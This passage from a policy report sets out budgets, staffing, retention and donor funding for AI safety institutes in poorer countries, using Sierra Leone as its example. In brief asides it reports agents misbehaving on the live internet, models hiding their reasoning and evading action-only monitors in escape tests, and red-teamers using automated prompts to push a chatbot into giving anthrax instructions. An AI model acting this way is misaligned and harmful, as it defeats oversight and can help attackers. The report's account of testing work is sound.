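Budgets also leave out what a government provides free, such as computing power or premises. The British institute has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, while an institute in Sierra Leone would have to rent its computing power. Pralle and colleagues report that the Saarland offered to cover the new national institute's rent for a time when German states were competing to host it.

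Britain's extra money seems to produce results. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their newest models listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none by the American one. But money may not be the only reason, because the US government had stopped its center from publishing its assessments in June.

### What three budgets could buy

Suppose Sierra Leone opened an institute with $1 million a year. A larger country might afford $5 million, about what Australia spends, and ten neighbours that each paid $2 million could give a shared institute $20 million. The following estimates use round numbers for prices and pay, which a real planner would replace with local quotations:

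- A technical post costs $60,000 a year in the smallest institute, $100,000 in the middle one and $160,000 in the largest, including taxes, pension and recruitment. The cost rises because the bigger institutes hire more people from abroad.
- Any other post costs half as much. These staff include managers, lawyers and specialists in health or languages.
- Three technical staff need three months to plan, run and report on one evaluation of a local service, such as a health chatbot.
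- Each of these evaluations uses 100,000 test conversations. A conversation costs four cents, including a second AI model to mark the answers.
- An agent test consists of 50 tasks with ten attempts at each. Short tasks cost $20 per attempt, or $10,000 for each model, and long tasks cost $100 per attempt, or $50,000 for each model.
- A rented machine with eight AI processors costs $3 per processor per hour, or about $210,000 for a full year.

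| | $1 million | $5 million | $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 8 | 22 | 60 |
| Other staff | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Salaries | $600,000 | $2.7m | $11.2m |
| Computing and model use | $200,000 | $1.2m | $5m |
| Secure premises and equipment | $100,000 | $600,000 | $1.8m |
| Outside experts, training, travel and reserve | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2m |

With $1 million, two teams of three could evaluate eight local services a year while the other two technical staff looked after software and security. The conversations would cost $32,000. Renting a machine for four months to run models that anyone can download would cost $70,000. Short agent tests on five models would cost $50,000, which leaves $48,000 for repeating tests that went wrong. The premises would be a few locked rooms in a university or ministry, with backup power and computers separate from the ministry's main network.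 This setup would be enough to test whether a chatbot gives safe advice in Krio, but the institute should refuse to hold unreleased models or dangerous biological material because it could not protect them adequately.

With $5 million, five teams could evaluate twenty services a year, and seven more people could work on agents, software and security. The institute could keep three rented machines running all year and run the long agent tests on six models. It could repeat some of the tests that the British or American institutes publish, which would give its government an independent check on their results. It would also need a secure room with its own network, because foreign partners would not send it sensitive findings without one.

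A $20 million institute could develop its own tests as well as use other people's. It might specialise in one severe danger, such as cyber-attacks on power grids, and pay outside experts to try the same tasks as the models. Even this institute would have less than a quarter of Britain's yearly budget, so covering every danger that Britain does would be unwise.

Salaries affect these estimates the most. If a technical post in the smallest institute cost $120,000 instead of $60,000, the same money would pay for four technical staff instead of eight. Cheaper models would help much less. The smallest institute spends $130,000 on using models, not counting the rented machine, so even free models would save only enough to hire two more people.

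Supervision also takes staff time. After the British institute's agents misbehaved on the live internet in July, Wählisch recommended continuous monitoring, strict controls on outside access and an independent process for reviewing serious incidents. If each attempt in an agent test lasts two hours and one person can watch ten attempts at once, a test of 500 attempts takes 100 hours to watch. Five such tests would take nearly a third of one person's working year. A small institute that can't spare anyone for this should run its agents without internet access.

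### Free tools and careful priorities

A new institute can use Britain's free testing software, Inspect, instead of writing its own. Inspect handles the routine parts of an evaluation, such as sending tasks to a model, giving it tools, recording its steps and scoring the results. If two engineers would otherwise spend a year building something similar, using Inspect saves the smallest institute $120,000, or 12% of its yearly budget. It also makes results easier to compare, because many other testers use it. DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point, and although the department is praising its own product, the software's wide use supports the claim.

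The Network also offers free guidance, which a new team could use as a checklist to avoid some mistakes that older institutes have already made. The guidance, published under the initials of the Network's new name (NAAIMES, 2026), follows the order in which an evaluator would work, starting with the purpose of the test and the choice of benchmark. According to AISI, it builds on an existing NIST document and adds advice on elicitation, keeping logs and finding faults. The British institute has also released an Engineering Playbook for evaluators.

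Even with free tools, a country has to collect its own local phrases, keep the software up to date and pay for the models.

The French institute advises evaluators to settle first what decision a test is meant to inform, and then to start with a light test. This suits a team with limited time. In Sierra Leone, the decision might be whether the health ministry renews its contract for the chatbot, and the ministry might say that it will demand changes if more than one answer in a thousand is dangerous. The institute also asks evaluators to state a test's limits clearly in their report.

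The team could begin with 200 messages about emergencies, which would use only a few dollars of model time. Several dangerous answers would be enough to send the product back to the developer. The ministry would learn less from a test with no failures. If *n* independent messages produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. For 200 messages, that is fifteen dangerous answers in a thousand. The team would need about 3,000 messages without a failure to support the ministry's limit of one in a thousand.

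The larger test would still cost only $120 in model use, but a nurse taking two minutes per answer would need 100 hours to check all 3,000, compared with less than seven for the first test. The light test should therefore come first. A second model can mark most of the answers, but the nurse still has to check a good sample of them, because an AI marker may misunderstand the same Krio phrases as the chatbot.

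The French advice also gives a small institute a good reason to decline a test if the ministry would renew the contract whatever the result. The team should test something else instead.

### Cheaper models and harder tests

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

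This helps anyone who repeats a fixed test, because Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of reaching the same score. But an institute that studies frontier models has to test the newest model on harder tasks each time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of software task a model can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would take. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

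Comparing models with people costs more when the tasks are longer. Suppose an institute wants to compare a model with skilled people on 50 tasks, has three people try each task, and pays them $100 an hour. With one-hour tasks, this costs $15,000. With 27-hour tasks, it costs $405,000, which is 40% of the smallest institute's budget. The institute could reuse published tasks and human timings, but developers may have trained their models on those tasks, which would make the scores misleading.

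The newest models are also harder to understand. The British institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. Testers can therefore no longer rely on a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something. The institute thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

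Both trends strengthen the case for testing local services at home and leaving tests for severe dangers to stronger institutes. Tests of local services are getting cheaper, and most are still fairly easy to mark. A nurse, for example, can tell whether a chatbot's answer would send a woman to a clinic without knowing how the model reached it. Tests for severe dangers need more time and expertise every year. An institute with $1 million could improve its tests of health chatbots each year on the same budget, but would probably fall behind within months if it tried to do its own frontier tests.

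### Hiring against industry pay

A testing team needs an unusual mix of skills. The Indian Express describes British red-teamers who tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. That work needs programmers who understand how models respond to such prompting, and a biologist to judge whether the answer would help an attacker. The British institute has drawn its staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

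The smallest institute could manage with a simpler mix. Its eight technical staff might be four software engineers, two machine-learning specialists, a security specialist and a statistician. Alongside the director and an administrator, a nurse and a linguist could fill the remaining two posts. None of them needs to be world-famous, but the senior machine-learning specialist must be good enough to tell when a model has underperformed because of a badly designed test.

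Bitkom argues that Germany should first recruit a technical leader with a top international reputation, because strong researchers will want to work with that person. Britain's taskforce similarly recruited well-known researchers and specialists from leading AI companies in its first eleven weeks, and the prime minister helped to persuade some of them. A small country may not attract someone so well known, but it can still choose the technical leader first and let that person pick the team. Buying expensive computers first would be a mistake, because nobody would know yet what to run on them.

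Pay is the most obvious difficulty. Staff at the British institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. That is high for a civil servant, but many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. Some described their time at the institute as a "tour of duty", a few years of public service before going back to industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used the same phrase in July when he told lawmakers that the American center needed money to recruit. Pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023, according to the payroll company Rise, cited by Pralle and colleagues.

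Some people will accept lower pay for interesting work. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the British institute, went there from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team can break a leading product's safeguards and then help the company repair them, which few other employers would let a 25-year-old do. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, and the company's value has since risen greatly.

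A tester in Freetown could find the work just as interesting, but would probably have fewer savings to fall back on. Local banks, phone companies and aid agencies would also want a good programmer, and foreign companies could offer remote work. Sierra Leone probably has to pay almost as much as these employers, though it does not need to match San Francisco salaries.

Instability drives people away, as well as money. The White House removed the American center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and his successor resigned a few months later. The Associated Press reports other departures. Well-qualified people have little reason to leave a secure job for an institute that may change its leader or purpose before they finish a project.

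### Germany's plan to escape the pay scales

Many governments fix salaries by grade and years of service, which leaves little room to pay more for a rare skill. Germany also has a rule that generally stops federally funded bodies from paying staff more than comparable federal employees. The country's digital minister wants "world-class experts" for the new institute, but Pralle and colleagues doubt that ordinary public pay will attract them.

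Several groups propose making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government. Kira (2025), a German centre that studies AI risks, recommended this form with an exemption from the pay rule, and Bitkom made the same case in 2026. Their model is SPRIND, a federal agency that funds risky inventions and already operates as a company. A special law lets SPRIND decide for itself to pay more when it has compelling reasons, so it can make a firm job offer without waiting for a ministry's approval.

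SPRIND can also carry over up to 30% of its federal allocation from one year to the next. The same rule would help any new institute, since hiring often takes longer than planned. An institute with a $5 million annual allocation could carry over up to $1.5 million and use it to pay staff hired the following year. Under ordinary budget rules, it might have to return the money or rush to buy equipment it does not need.

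Becoming a company would not solve the pay problem by itself. Pralle and colleagues stress that the benefits depend on a law that grants the exemptions, and they leave open whether a public agency could get similar freedom. As the company's sole owner, the government could appoint its director, give instructions and demand information. Pralle and colleagues reasonably count these powers as democratic control, but a minister could also use them to discourage an embarrassing study. Any law that frees the institute to pay more should therefore protect its right to publish.

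Germany has loosened its pay rule before, but that change would not help a safety institute much. Bundesregierung's *Freedom of Science Act expanded* describes a cabinet decision to let some non-profit research bodies pay scientists more than comparable federal employees. The change covers organisations that do not use public funds for salaries, and a safety institute would almost certainly pay its staff with public money.

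Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, but would release the money in stages as the institute hires top people. This would avoid paying for an expensive laboratory that nobody can run. It could also make hiring harder, because later funding would still be uncertain when the first candidates joined. A sensible compromise would guarantee several years of salaries at the start and hold back only the money for computers and expansion. Bitkom's advice also reflects the interests of its members, which include nearly all the global technology companies, and it wants the institute to have no regulatory role.

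In July the German government said it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal form, so nobody knows whether the company idea will work. A poorer country can still copy parts of it. Malaysia has already put its national AI body into a limited company, and a small country could create a special pay grade for perhaps ten testers without founding a company. Other civil servants would probably resent the higher pay. The government could defend it more easily if it published the salaries and paid them only for skills it had tried and failed to hire at normal rates.

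### Keeping people after training them

Training people does little for an institute if they then leave the country. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied authors at a leading AI conference for its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024). Only about a fifth of those with a first degree from India were working there in 2022, up from almost none in 2019. For Africa, the best comparison may be doctors. Clemens and Pettersson (2008), in *New data on African health professionals abroad*, estimated that about a fifth of African-born doctors were working in rich countries in 2000.

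Neither figure predicts how many testers an African institute would lose. The Indian researchers belonged to a small elite that companies worldwide wanted to hire, and the figures for doctors are more than 25 years old. But even moderate losses would hurt a small team. If two of the smallest institute's eight technical staff left each year and each replacement took six months to train, the institute would lose an eighth of its technical capacity to training alone. If its only security specialist left, it might have to stop testing agents until it found another.

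Some of the better evidence on bringing professionals back from abroad comes from Malaysia, where the Returning Expert Programme gives them tax breaks and other benefits. In *Global Migration of Talent and Tax Incentives* (2016), Del Carpio, Özden and colleagues compared applicants who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed out. Approval raised the chance of returning by about 40% for applicants who already had a job offer in Malaysia, but had no clear effect on those without one. So a tax break seems to work best when a job is waiting, and a new institute could provide that job. The study provides less evidence on whether people stay for good.

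Through secondments, a small institute can send staff to work temporarily at another institute or host staff from one. Sending two testers from Freetown to London for six months would teach them a great deal, but it might cost $80,000 and introduce them to employers who could pay several times their salary. Bringing one experienced tester to Freetown for three months might cost $30,000 and would train the whole team on its own projects. A small institute should usually host a visitor first and reserve secondments abroad for staff who have already worked at the institute for a year or two.

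Fellowships carry the same risk as places abroad. A fellow who goes for a few months, keeps a post and salary in Freetown and works on a Sierra Leonean problem has more reason to come back than one who leaves for a two-year degree with no job to return to. Some governments also make trainees repay the cost if they leave early. This protects the budget, but it may put off the best candidates, and a rich employer can pay the debt.

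People who have emigrated can help without moving back. A Sierra Leonean engineer at a London bank might review test plans one day a week, or join the team for a month before a large evaluation. Such posts are better suited to work that the team can share safely than to confidential tests, especially if the person's main employer sells AI products.

University partnerships probably offer the most to a small institute, because they keep bringing in new people. A lecturer could spend half the week at the institute and half teaching, and students could learn by helping to collect phrases and check answers. When a tester left for industry, the institute would already know several possible replacements. The lecturer might also stay longer, since a joint post offers research and job security that a short government contract does not. However, AI safety institutes are too new to show whether joint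 posts, or any of the other schemes, keep people for long.

An institute should plan for staff to leave. Two people should know how to run each important test, and the team should write down its methods as it goes. New staff should get contracts of at least three years, because a tester who spends six months learning the job and leaves after a year does only six months of full work.

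## Who would pay for institutes in poorer countries

If 40 poorer countries each opened an institute with a budget of $5 million a year, about what Australia spends on its institute, they would need $200 million a year in total. If each country chose the smallest useful team, at about $1 million a year, the total would be $40 million a year.

Both sums are tiny beside what the AI industry spends. Anthropic's operating expenses alone were more than $12 billion in 2025, according to CNA, or about $200 million every six days. Venture capitalists put $258.7 billion into AI that year, as Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) reports, and the 40 institutes would cost less than 0.1% of that. So the world has enough money, but it is harder to find a funder who will pay every year and put up with unwelcome findings.

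| Source | Likely size | Reliability | Influence for the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| National budgets | Small in the poorest countries | Fairly good once the institute has its own budget line | Ministers can discourage embarrassing work |
| Bilateral aid (from one government to another country) | Often a few million dollars per project | Changes with the donor's politics | The donor picks the countries, partners and subjects |
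| Philanthropy | Modest | Usually one to three years | The foundation picks the subject but seldom sells AI |
| AI companies | Potentially the largest, but mostly free use of their products | Companies can stop when they like | High, because the institute may have to test the payer's products |
| Pooled fund (many donors, common rules) | $1 billion to $3 billion proposed for AI | Depends on donors renewing their pledges | Shared among donors, though the largest usually have the most |

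### Taxpayers at home and abroad

A government that pays for its own testers can decide what they test. Sierra Leone could put the Krio health chatbot first without finding a donor who is interested in it. But a finance ministry that is short of money for clinics may find even $1 million hard to justify, especially for a team that succeeds mostly by preventing accidents, which is hard to see. Domestic funding doesn't guarantee independence, since the American government stopped its own center from publishing assessments.

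Bilateral aid has already paid for some AI safety work in Africa. Britain's foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) run the AI for Development programme, which supports the African safety hub at the University of Cape Town. Britain announced the programme in November 2023 as part of an £80 million collaboration with Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners. Safety is one part of the programme, but most of its work is on using AI for development.

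Individual grants can be small. IDRC's *Addressing global AI challenge* describes C$1.5 million (about US$1.1 million) for computing power, on top of a Canadian commitment of C$16 million. IDRC says the spending fits well with Canada's own AI agenda and can expand partnerships with emerging markets. These aims are legitimate, but a donor that has them will more readily pay for computers than for a team that might advise against buying Canadian software.

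Newer donors may offer more. The United Arab Emirates has a $1 billion AI for Development initiative for African countries, according to AI Spectrum India. Emirati AI companies are also looking for customers in Africa, so a recipient should check whether the money is tied to using a particular supplier.

The main weakness of aid is that donors can cut it for reasons unrelated to the recipient. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) cites preliminary figures that show the largest annual fall in official aid on record. An institute that relied on one donor could close after an election in the donor country, even if its work was excellent.

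### Foundations

Foundations can move faster than aid ministries and often accept more risk. In a September 2026 white paper, the Emirates Foundation, the Emirati philanthropy envoy Badr Jafar and the consultancy Oliver Wyman list independent evaluation among the things philanthropy should fund because investors and governments neglect it. The need is evident in Gates Foundation figures, quoted by Khaleej Times, that put the error rate of leading speech-recognition systems below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language. A small team could run such a comparison with a modest grant.

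The same white paper points out that institutions take a decade to build, while most grants last one to three years. A foundation could pay for an institute's software, first test questions and first few salaries, but a tester with a secure job might not leave it for a post that ends in eighteen months.

Existing funds also tend to be small. The European AI & Society Fund, a joint fund of philanthropic donors, has awarded €13.6 million to organisations in 27 countries since 2020, according to the fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. That is about $16 million, enough to run an institute that spends $5 million a year for a little over three years.

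Current AI, a foundation that France launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, is much bigger. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) lists Google, Salesforce and an Omidyar Network initiative called the AI Collaborative among its backers. It began with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The starting sum could run all 40 institutes for two years, but Current AI funds AI "public goods" in general, so testers would have to compete for grants with people who want to build things.

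### AI companies and their credits

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million (about $268 million) in model credits, which let people use a company's models for free. The initiative includes a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The credits are for biological research, not the British institute's safety tests, but they show how much a company may offer a government and in what form. Their maximum face value is twice the £100 million that the government is putting into the laboratory, and more than a year's funding for the 40 institutes.

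Such an offer would not help an institute much, because it cannot pay its staff in credits. At the prices in the previous section, a $5 million institute that evaluated twenty local services and ran long agent tests on six models would spend about $380,000 a year on model use. Free use of every model would save it less than 8% of its budget. The credits also probably cost the companies less than their face value, since running a model usually costs less than customers pay.

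The conditions attached to funding matter as much as the amount. TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony* reported that nobody had yet announced the terms on which the British laboratory would get its credits. Bad terms could let a company veto an institute's publications or end its credits at short notice. The company might also be able to see which questions the testers were sending, and could fix those answers without fixing the wider problem.

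OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes another programme, which offers "trusted developers" free use of a model for the life sciences. OpenAI can reasonably choose who uses a powerful biology model, but a tester who needs the company's trust to keep working has a reason to be lenient with it.

Personal ties can raise doubts too. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the British laboratory from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. This does not show improper influence, but a country with only a handful of AI experts would find it even harder than Britain to keep its advisers, testers and suppliers apart.

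Companies also give cash. In 2024 Google announced a $120 million fund for AI education, which works with non-profit groups to offer training in local languages, according to The Decoder's *Google commits $120 million to global AI education*. These courses could train future testers, though they also create customers, and the fund is not for independent oversight.

A legally required fee would be safer than a gift. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from fees that drug companies must pay, and a company cannot stop paying because it dislikes a decision. Sierra Leone would struggle to impose such a fee alone, because a developer could leave such a small market. A regional group of countries would have a better chance.

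### The proposed Global Fund for AI

UN Secretary-General Guterres wants governments, foundations and companies to pay into the Global Fund for AI. The plan is in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025), a report to the General Assembly. The report divides countries into five tiers of AI maturity, because a country with unreliable electricity needs different help from one ready to train its own models.

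| Tier | Typical position | Most likely funding |
|---|---|---|
| 0: "AI nascent" | No AI strategy, or no plan to carry it out; weak internet and power supply; very few experts | Taxes, aid and philanthropy |
| 1: "AI experimenters" | Often a strategy; basic computers in universities or ministries; early trials in health, schools or farming | Taxes, aid and philanthropy |
| 2: "AI ready" | A national data centre or computing cluster; some start-ups; better coordination in government | Philanthropy combined with development banks and private partners |
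| 3: "AI-enabled" | AI in wide use; skilled workers; access to advanced cloud computing | A similar combination, with private investment easier to attract |
| 4: "AI developers" | Trains large models and does leading research | Mostly private investors and lenders |

The fund would focus on countries in tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1. Guterres expects most of them to be least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. Sierra Leone is a least developed country, so it would probably qualify.

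The goal is for each country to have a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", meaning a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and international cooperation. Guterres expects this minimum to be similar in size in most countries at first. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59% of all UN members.

This plan is for general AI capacity and sets aside no share for safety institutes. The closest thing to one is the national AI centre that a country would set up when moving from tier 0 to tier 1. The centre would manage shared computers, lead training, study what each sector needs and take part in international work on standards. It could house a testing team, but the plan doesn't require one. Sierra Leone would have to argue that checking a Krio chatbot counts as basic capacity, and its proposal would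 compete with proposals for computers and courses. It would have a fair case, because the minimum capacity is also meant to help officials write risk guidelines and to support safe experiments with AI.

Guterres proposes initial commitments of $1 billion to $3 billion to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Running 40 institutes for four years at $5 million a year each would cost $800 million, which is 80% of the smaller fund or 27% of the larger one. No fund for general capacity would spend that much on testing. A tenth of the larger fund would provide $75 million a year for four years, enough for 15 institutes at $5 million or 75 at $1 million. A tenth of the smaller fund would support five institutes at the higher budget or 25 at the lower.

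A steering committee would guide the fund's decisions. Its members would include donors, UN bodies, representatives of the countries receiving money and other groups. Independent experts would assess proposals. An advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say, and the fund would publish its contributions and decisions. The plan does not specify how votes would be split among committee members, so it is unclear whether recipients could outvote donors.

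Guterres raised the fund's target to $3 billion in a February 2026 speech in New Delhi, published by the United Nations. He said this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. No donor appears to have pledged anything since. In July the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said that the UN would not set up the fund before September and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). In mid-September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund only as something Guterres had called for.

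AI now gets plenty of attention at the UN, but money has been much slower to arrive. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's September debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN has a pooled fund for digital cooperation, with a section for AI governance. The first donor joined in November 2023, and its donors include Germany, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the Gates Foundation. The fund's commitments totalled $8.6 million by March 2026, according to UNDP's *DCF 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and Guterres is asking for about 350 times that amount.

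Other large funding announcements may not fill the gap. An African AI summit resolved in early 2025 to create a $60 billion fund for the continent, but the United Nations report warns that several such announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries it was meant for, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might get nothing from any of the recent plans.

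### Levies, bonds and debt relief

Because ordinary aid is scarce, Guterres suggests less common ways to raise money. One is for big technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions, or one to five cents on a $100 purchase. Raising $200 million a year for the 40 institutes would require $2 trillion of these transactions at the lower rate or $400 billion at the higher one.

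Guterres compares this with the airline ticket charge that helps to fund Unitaid, which works to make treatments for diseases such as HIV cheaper and easier to get. The charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. But it is a poor model for a donation, because France and the other participating governments made it compulsory, so an airline could not save money by staying out.

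A closer comparison is the Cali Fund, which governments created through UN biodiversity talks in 2024. It asks companies that profit from digital genetic data to give 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their turnover. By October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085 of the billions it was supposed to raise, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). That would run one $5 million-a-year institute for about half a day. Payment is voluntary, few countries give companies any incentive to pay, and experts say that firms want stronger rules and safeguards first. Paying also raises a company's costs relative to rivals that don't pay. The AI contribution would have the same weakness unless governments made it compulsory or most of the large platforms joined together.

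The other precedent Guterres mentions, the universal service fund, is better. Many countries require phone companies to pay into one to extend networks to areas that would be unprofitable to serve. A government could charge AI suppliers 2% of the value of public contracts. If it bought $10 million of AI a year, it would raise $200,000, a fifth of the smallest institute's budget. The suppliers would probably raise their prices to match. The institute would also lose income whenever it persuaded a ministry not to buy, so the money should go to the treasury first.

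Bonds can make money promised for later years available sooner. Donor governments made legally binding promises to pay for vaccines over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank, acting as treasury manager, turned those promises into bonds. Investors' money went straight to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the donors' later payments repaid the investors. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

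Institutes would gain less than vaccine programmes from bonds backed by donors' promises. If donors promised $20 million a year for ten years and the interest rate were 5%, investors would pay about $154 million for those promises today, before fees, and the other $46 million would go on interest. That makes sense for vaccines that save lives now, or for a data centre that a country has to pay for all at once, but an institute mostly pays salaries, which fall due every month. Without a bond, the same $20 million a year could run four institutes, each costing $5 million a year, for ten years. Institutes should still copy the vaccine scheme's use of binding long-term promises.

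Debt relief is even harder to turn into salaries. Suppose Sierra Leone owed a foreign government $5 million, and the creditor cancelled the debt on condition that Sierra Leone spend the same amount on an institute over five years. The country would have an institute and a smaller debt, but no extra cash. If it would never have repaid the debt, the deal would leave it with less cash. A deal helps more when the creditor cancels clearly more debt than it asks the country to spend.

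Guterres also suggests loans from development banks alongside the fund's grants, and donations from cryptocurrency exchanges. Loans suit projects that will earn money, and an institute will not. Donations from exchanges would rise and fall with the cryptocurrency market.

### What donors did to the health funds

Guterres's strongest model for the Global Fund for AI is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria (the health fund). It has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and worked in over 100 countries. National groups design the programmes, independent experts review them, and later payments depend on results. Yet in its latest funding round, the health fund raised only $12.64 billion of the $18 billion it asked for, or 70%, according to allAfrica.

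Human Rights Watch's *Donor Nation Cuts to Global Health Financing Affect Millions* reports that nine of the ten leading donors gave less than before. The United States cut its pledge from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, Japan cut its pledge by more than half, and Germany by more than a quarter. Britain and Canada also reduced theirs. Norway raised its pledge only slightly, from $193.2 million to $195.7 million. Some poorer countries also pledged more. India increased its pledge by 20% and Côte d'Ivoire by 30%, and South Africa more than doubled its own.

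These results are a bad sign for a new AI fund, which would start without the health fund's record of treating people and saving lives. The United States still supplied more than a third of the health fund's latest total. It opposes UN governance of AI, so it is unlikely to make a similar contribution to a UN AI fund.

Climate funds have had mixed results. At the UN climate conference in November 2026, the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change, received pledges of $50.2 million against an annual target of at least $300 million, according to Yeni Şafak's *COP31 pledges to Adaptation Fund reach only $50.2 million*. The United States, Britain, Canada, France and Australia pledged nothing. All five belong to the institutes' Network and would be obvious donors to new institutes. But the Global Environment Facility, which has existed since the 1990s, secured an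 initial $3.9 billion for the four years to June 2030, according to GreentechLead's *Global Environment Facility secures $3.9 billion pledge*. Donors will apparently still support an established fund they trust.

The UN's own finances make the request more awkward. In January 2026, Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" because member states were not paying what they owed. The UN also had to credit governments for "unspent" money that some of them had never paid. In mid-2026 the General Assembly ended this practice, which would have cost the UN about $1.3 billion in 2027, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses New Methodology for Unspent Funds*. This averted the immediate danger, but the UN is still short of cash because of late and missing payments.

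A voluntary AI fund would have a separate account, so it would not have to pay for the UN's other work, but it would still need staff. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* notes that the UN's digital technology office has only a handful of secure posts and also relies heavily on voluntary contributions.

Raising $200 million a year could still be possible. Over three years that would be $600 million, less than 5% of what the health fund raised for the same length of time. The $40 million version would cost less each year than the Adaptation Fund's disappointing total. But donors would be right to ask whether they should fund a chatbot test before tuberculosis treatment. Institutes will have a better answer if they start by testing products that clinics already use, because one test could prevent harm to many patients.

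### Keeping donors and companies at a distance

The simplest protection against losing a donor is to have several funders. If a donor that supplies $3 million of an institute's $5 million budget leaves, the institute loses more than the whole salary bill in the earlier estimate. Capping each donor's share at a fifth of the budget would limit the loss from any one departure to $1 million, which the institute could survive by postponing tests and leaving some posts empty.

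Funders should also pay for the institute's yearly plan rather than for particular tests. Otherwise a government could pay only for tests of a rival country's models, or a company only for tests that its own product would pass. Pooled funds do not entirely prevent donors from directing their money. Private donors to the health fund have earmarked $306 million for certain priorities, more than the $260 million its board approved for such work from the main pledges.

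The health fund gives half of its board's twenty voting seats to donors and half to recipient countries and civil society. A decision needs a two-thirds majority in each half, so neither side can impose its wishes on the other. Guterres's proposed AI fund could adopt this rule without much difficulty, although large donors might then give less.

An institute could accept cash from companies only through a pooled fund and pay the normal price to use the models it tests. At $380,000 a year, an institute with a $5 million budget can afford that. One with a $1 million budget might need credits from a company. It should then get a written commitment to provide them for several years, with no conditions on publication, and disclose them in every report on that company's products. Tech Policy Press argues that the UN also needs clear and consistent criteria for vetting outside money and must design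 any AI fund to prevent conflicts of interest.

Payment by results needs more care here than at the health fund, which can count people on treatment. Paying an institute for finding dangerous products would give it a reason to exaggerate, while paying it for approvals could lead it to overlook faults. Donors could instead pay for completed tests that the institute has published in full and an outside expert has checked.

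### When the grants end

Guterres wants the AI fund to be temporary, with clear goals and an exit strategy once it has met them. That suits a project such as writing a national strategy better than it suits an institute, because companies will keep releasing new models after the fund has closed.

The health fund is now pushing countries to take over more of their own costs. Its board has approved larger contributions from governments, more focus on the poorest countries with the most disease, and timetables for moving countries off its grants. Its executive director, Peter Sands, said the fund has helped countries do this before, but not at this scale or pace. Governments that receive both health and AI grants may therefore have to find money for HIV clinics just as an AI grant runs out.

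Sudden cuts can also hide the damage they do. Human Rights Watch interviewed 47 aid workers and recipients in Indonesia, Laos and Nepal, and some warned that less money would mean less monitoring, so nobody would see the full effect. Cutting an institute's funding would cause the same problem. If Sierra Leone's testers lost their jobs, the Krio chatbot would go on giving advice, and the ministry might assume the advice was sound because it received no bad reports.

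A gradual handover would reduce the risk. For an institute that costs $1 million a year, donors could pay $900,000 in the first year and $100,000 less each year after that, while the government paid the rest. The donors would pay $4.5 million over nine years, and the government would pay everything from the tenth year. Forty such grants would cost donors $180 million, or $900 million if each institute cost $5 million a year. The smallest version of the Global Fund for AI could cover the $900 million, but only if the fund lasted nine years instead of two to four.

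The government should commit to paying its rising share of the costs before the institute opens, and the institute should set aside some of its early funding. If the government later failed to pay, a six-month reserve would give the staff time to finish their tests and look for another funder. They could also publish their software and the less sensitive test questions so that a university or a neighbouring country could continue the work.

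## Whether new institutes can get access to the most advanced models

An institute with secure funding still needs models to test. Access to a product such as a health chatbot that speaks Krio is usually easy to get, because the ministry that buys it can ask for access in the contract. Access to frontier models is harder to get, because their developers choose who may test them early and under what conditions. In 2026 the American government began to intervene in those choices.

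### Four levels of access

| Access | What a tester can learn | What a tester would miss |
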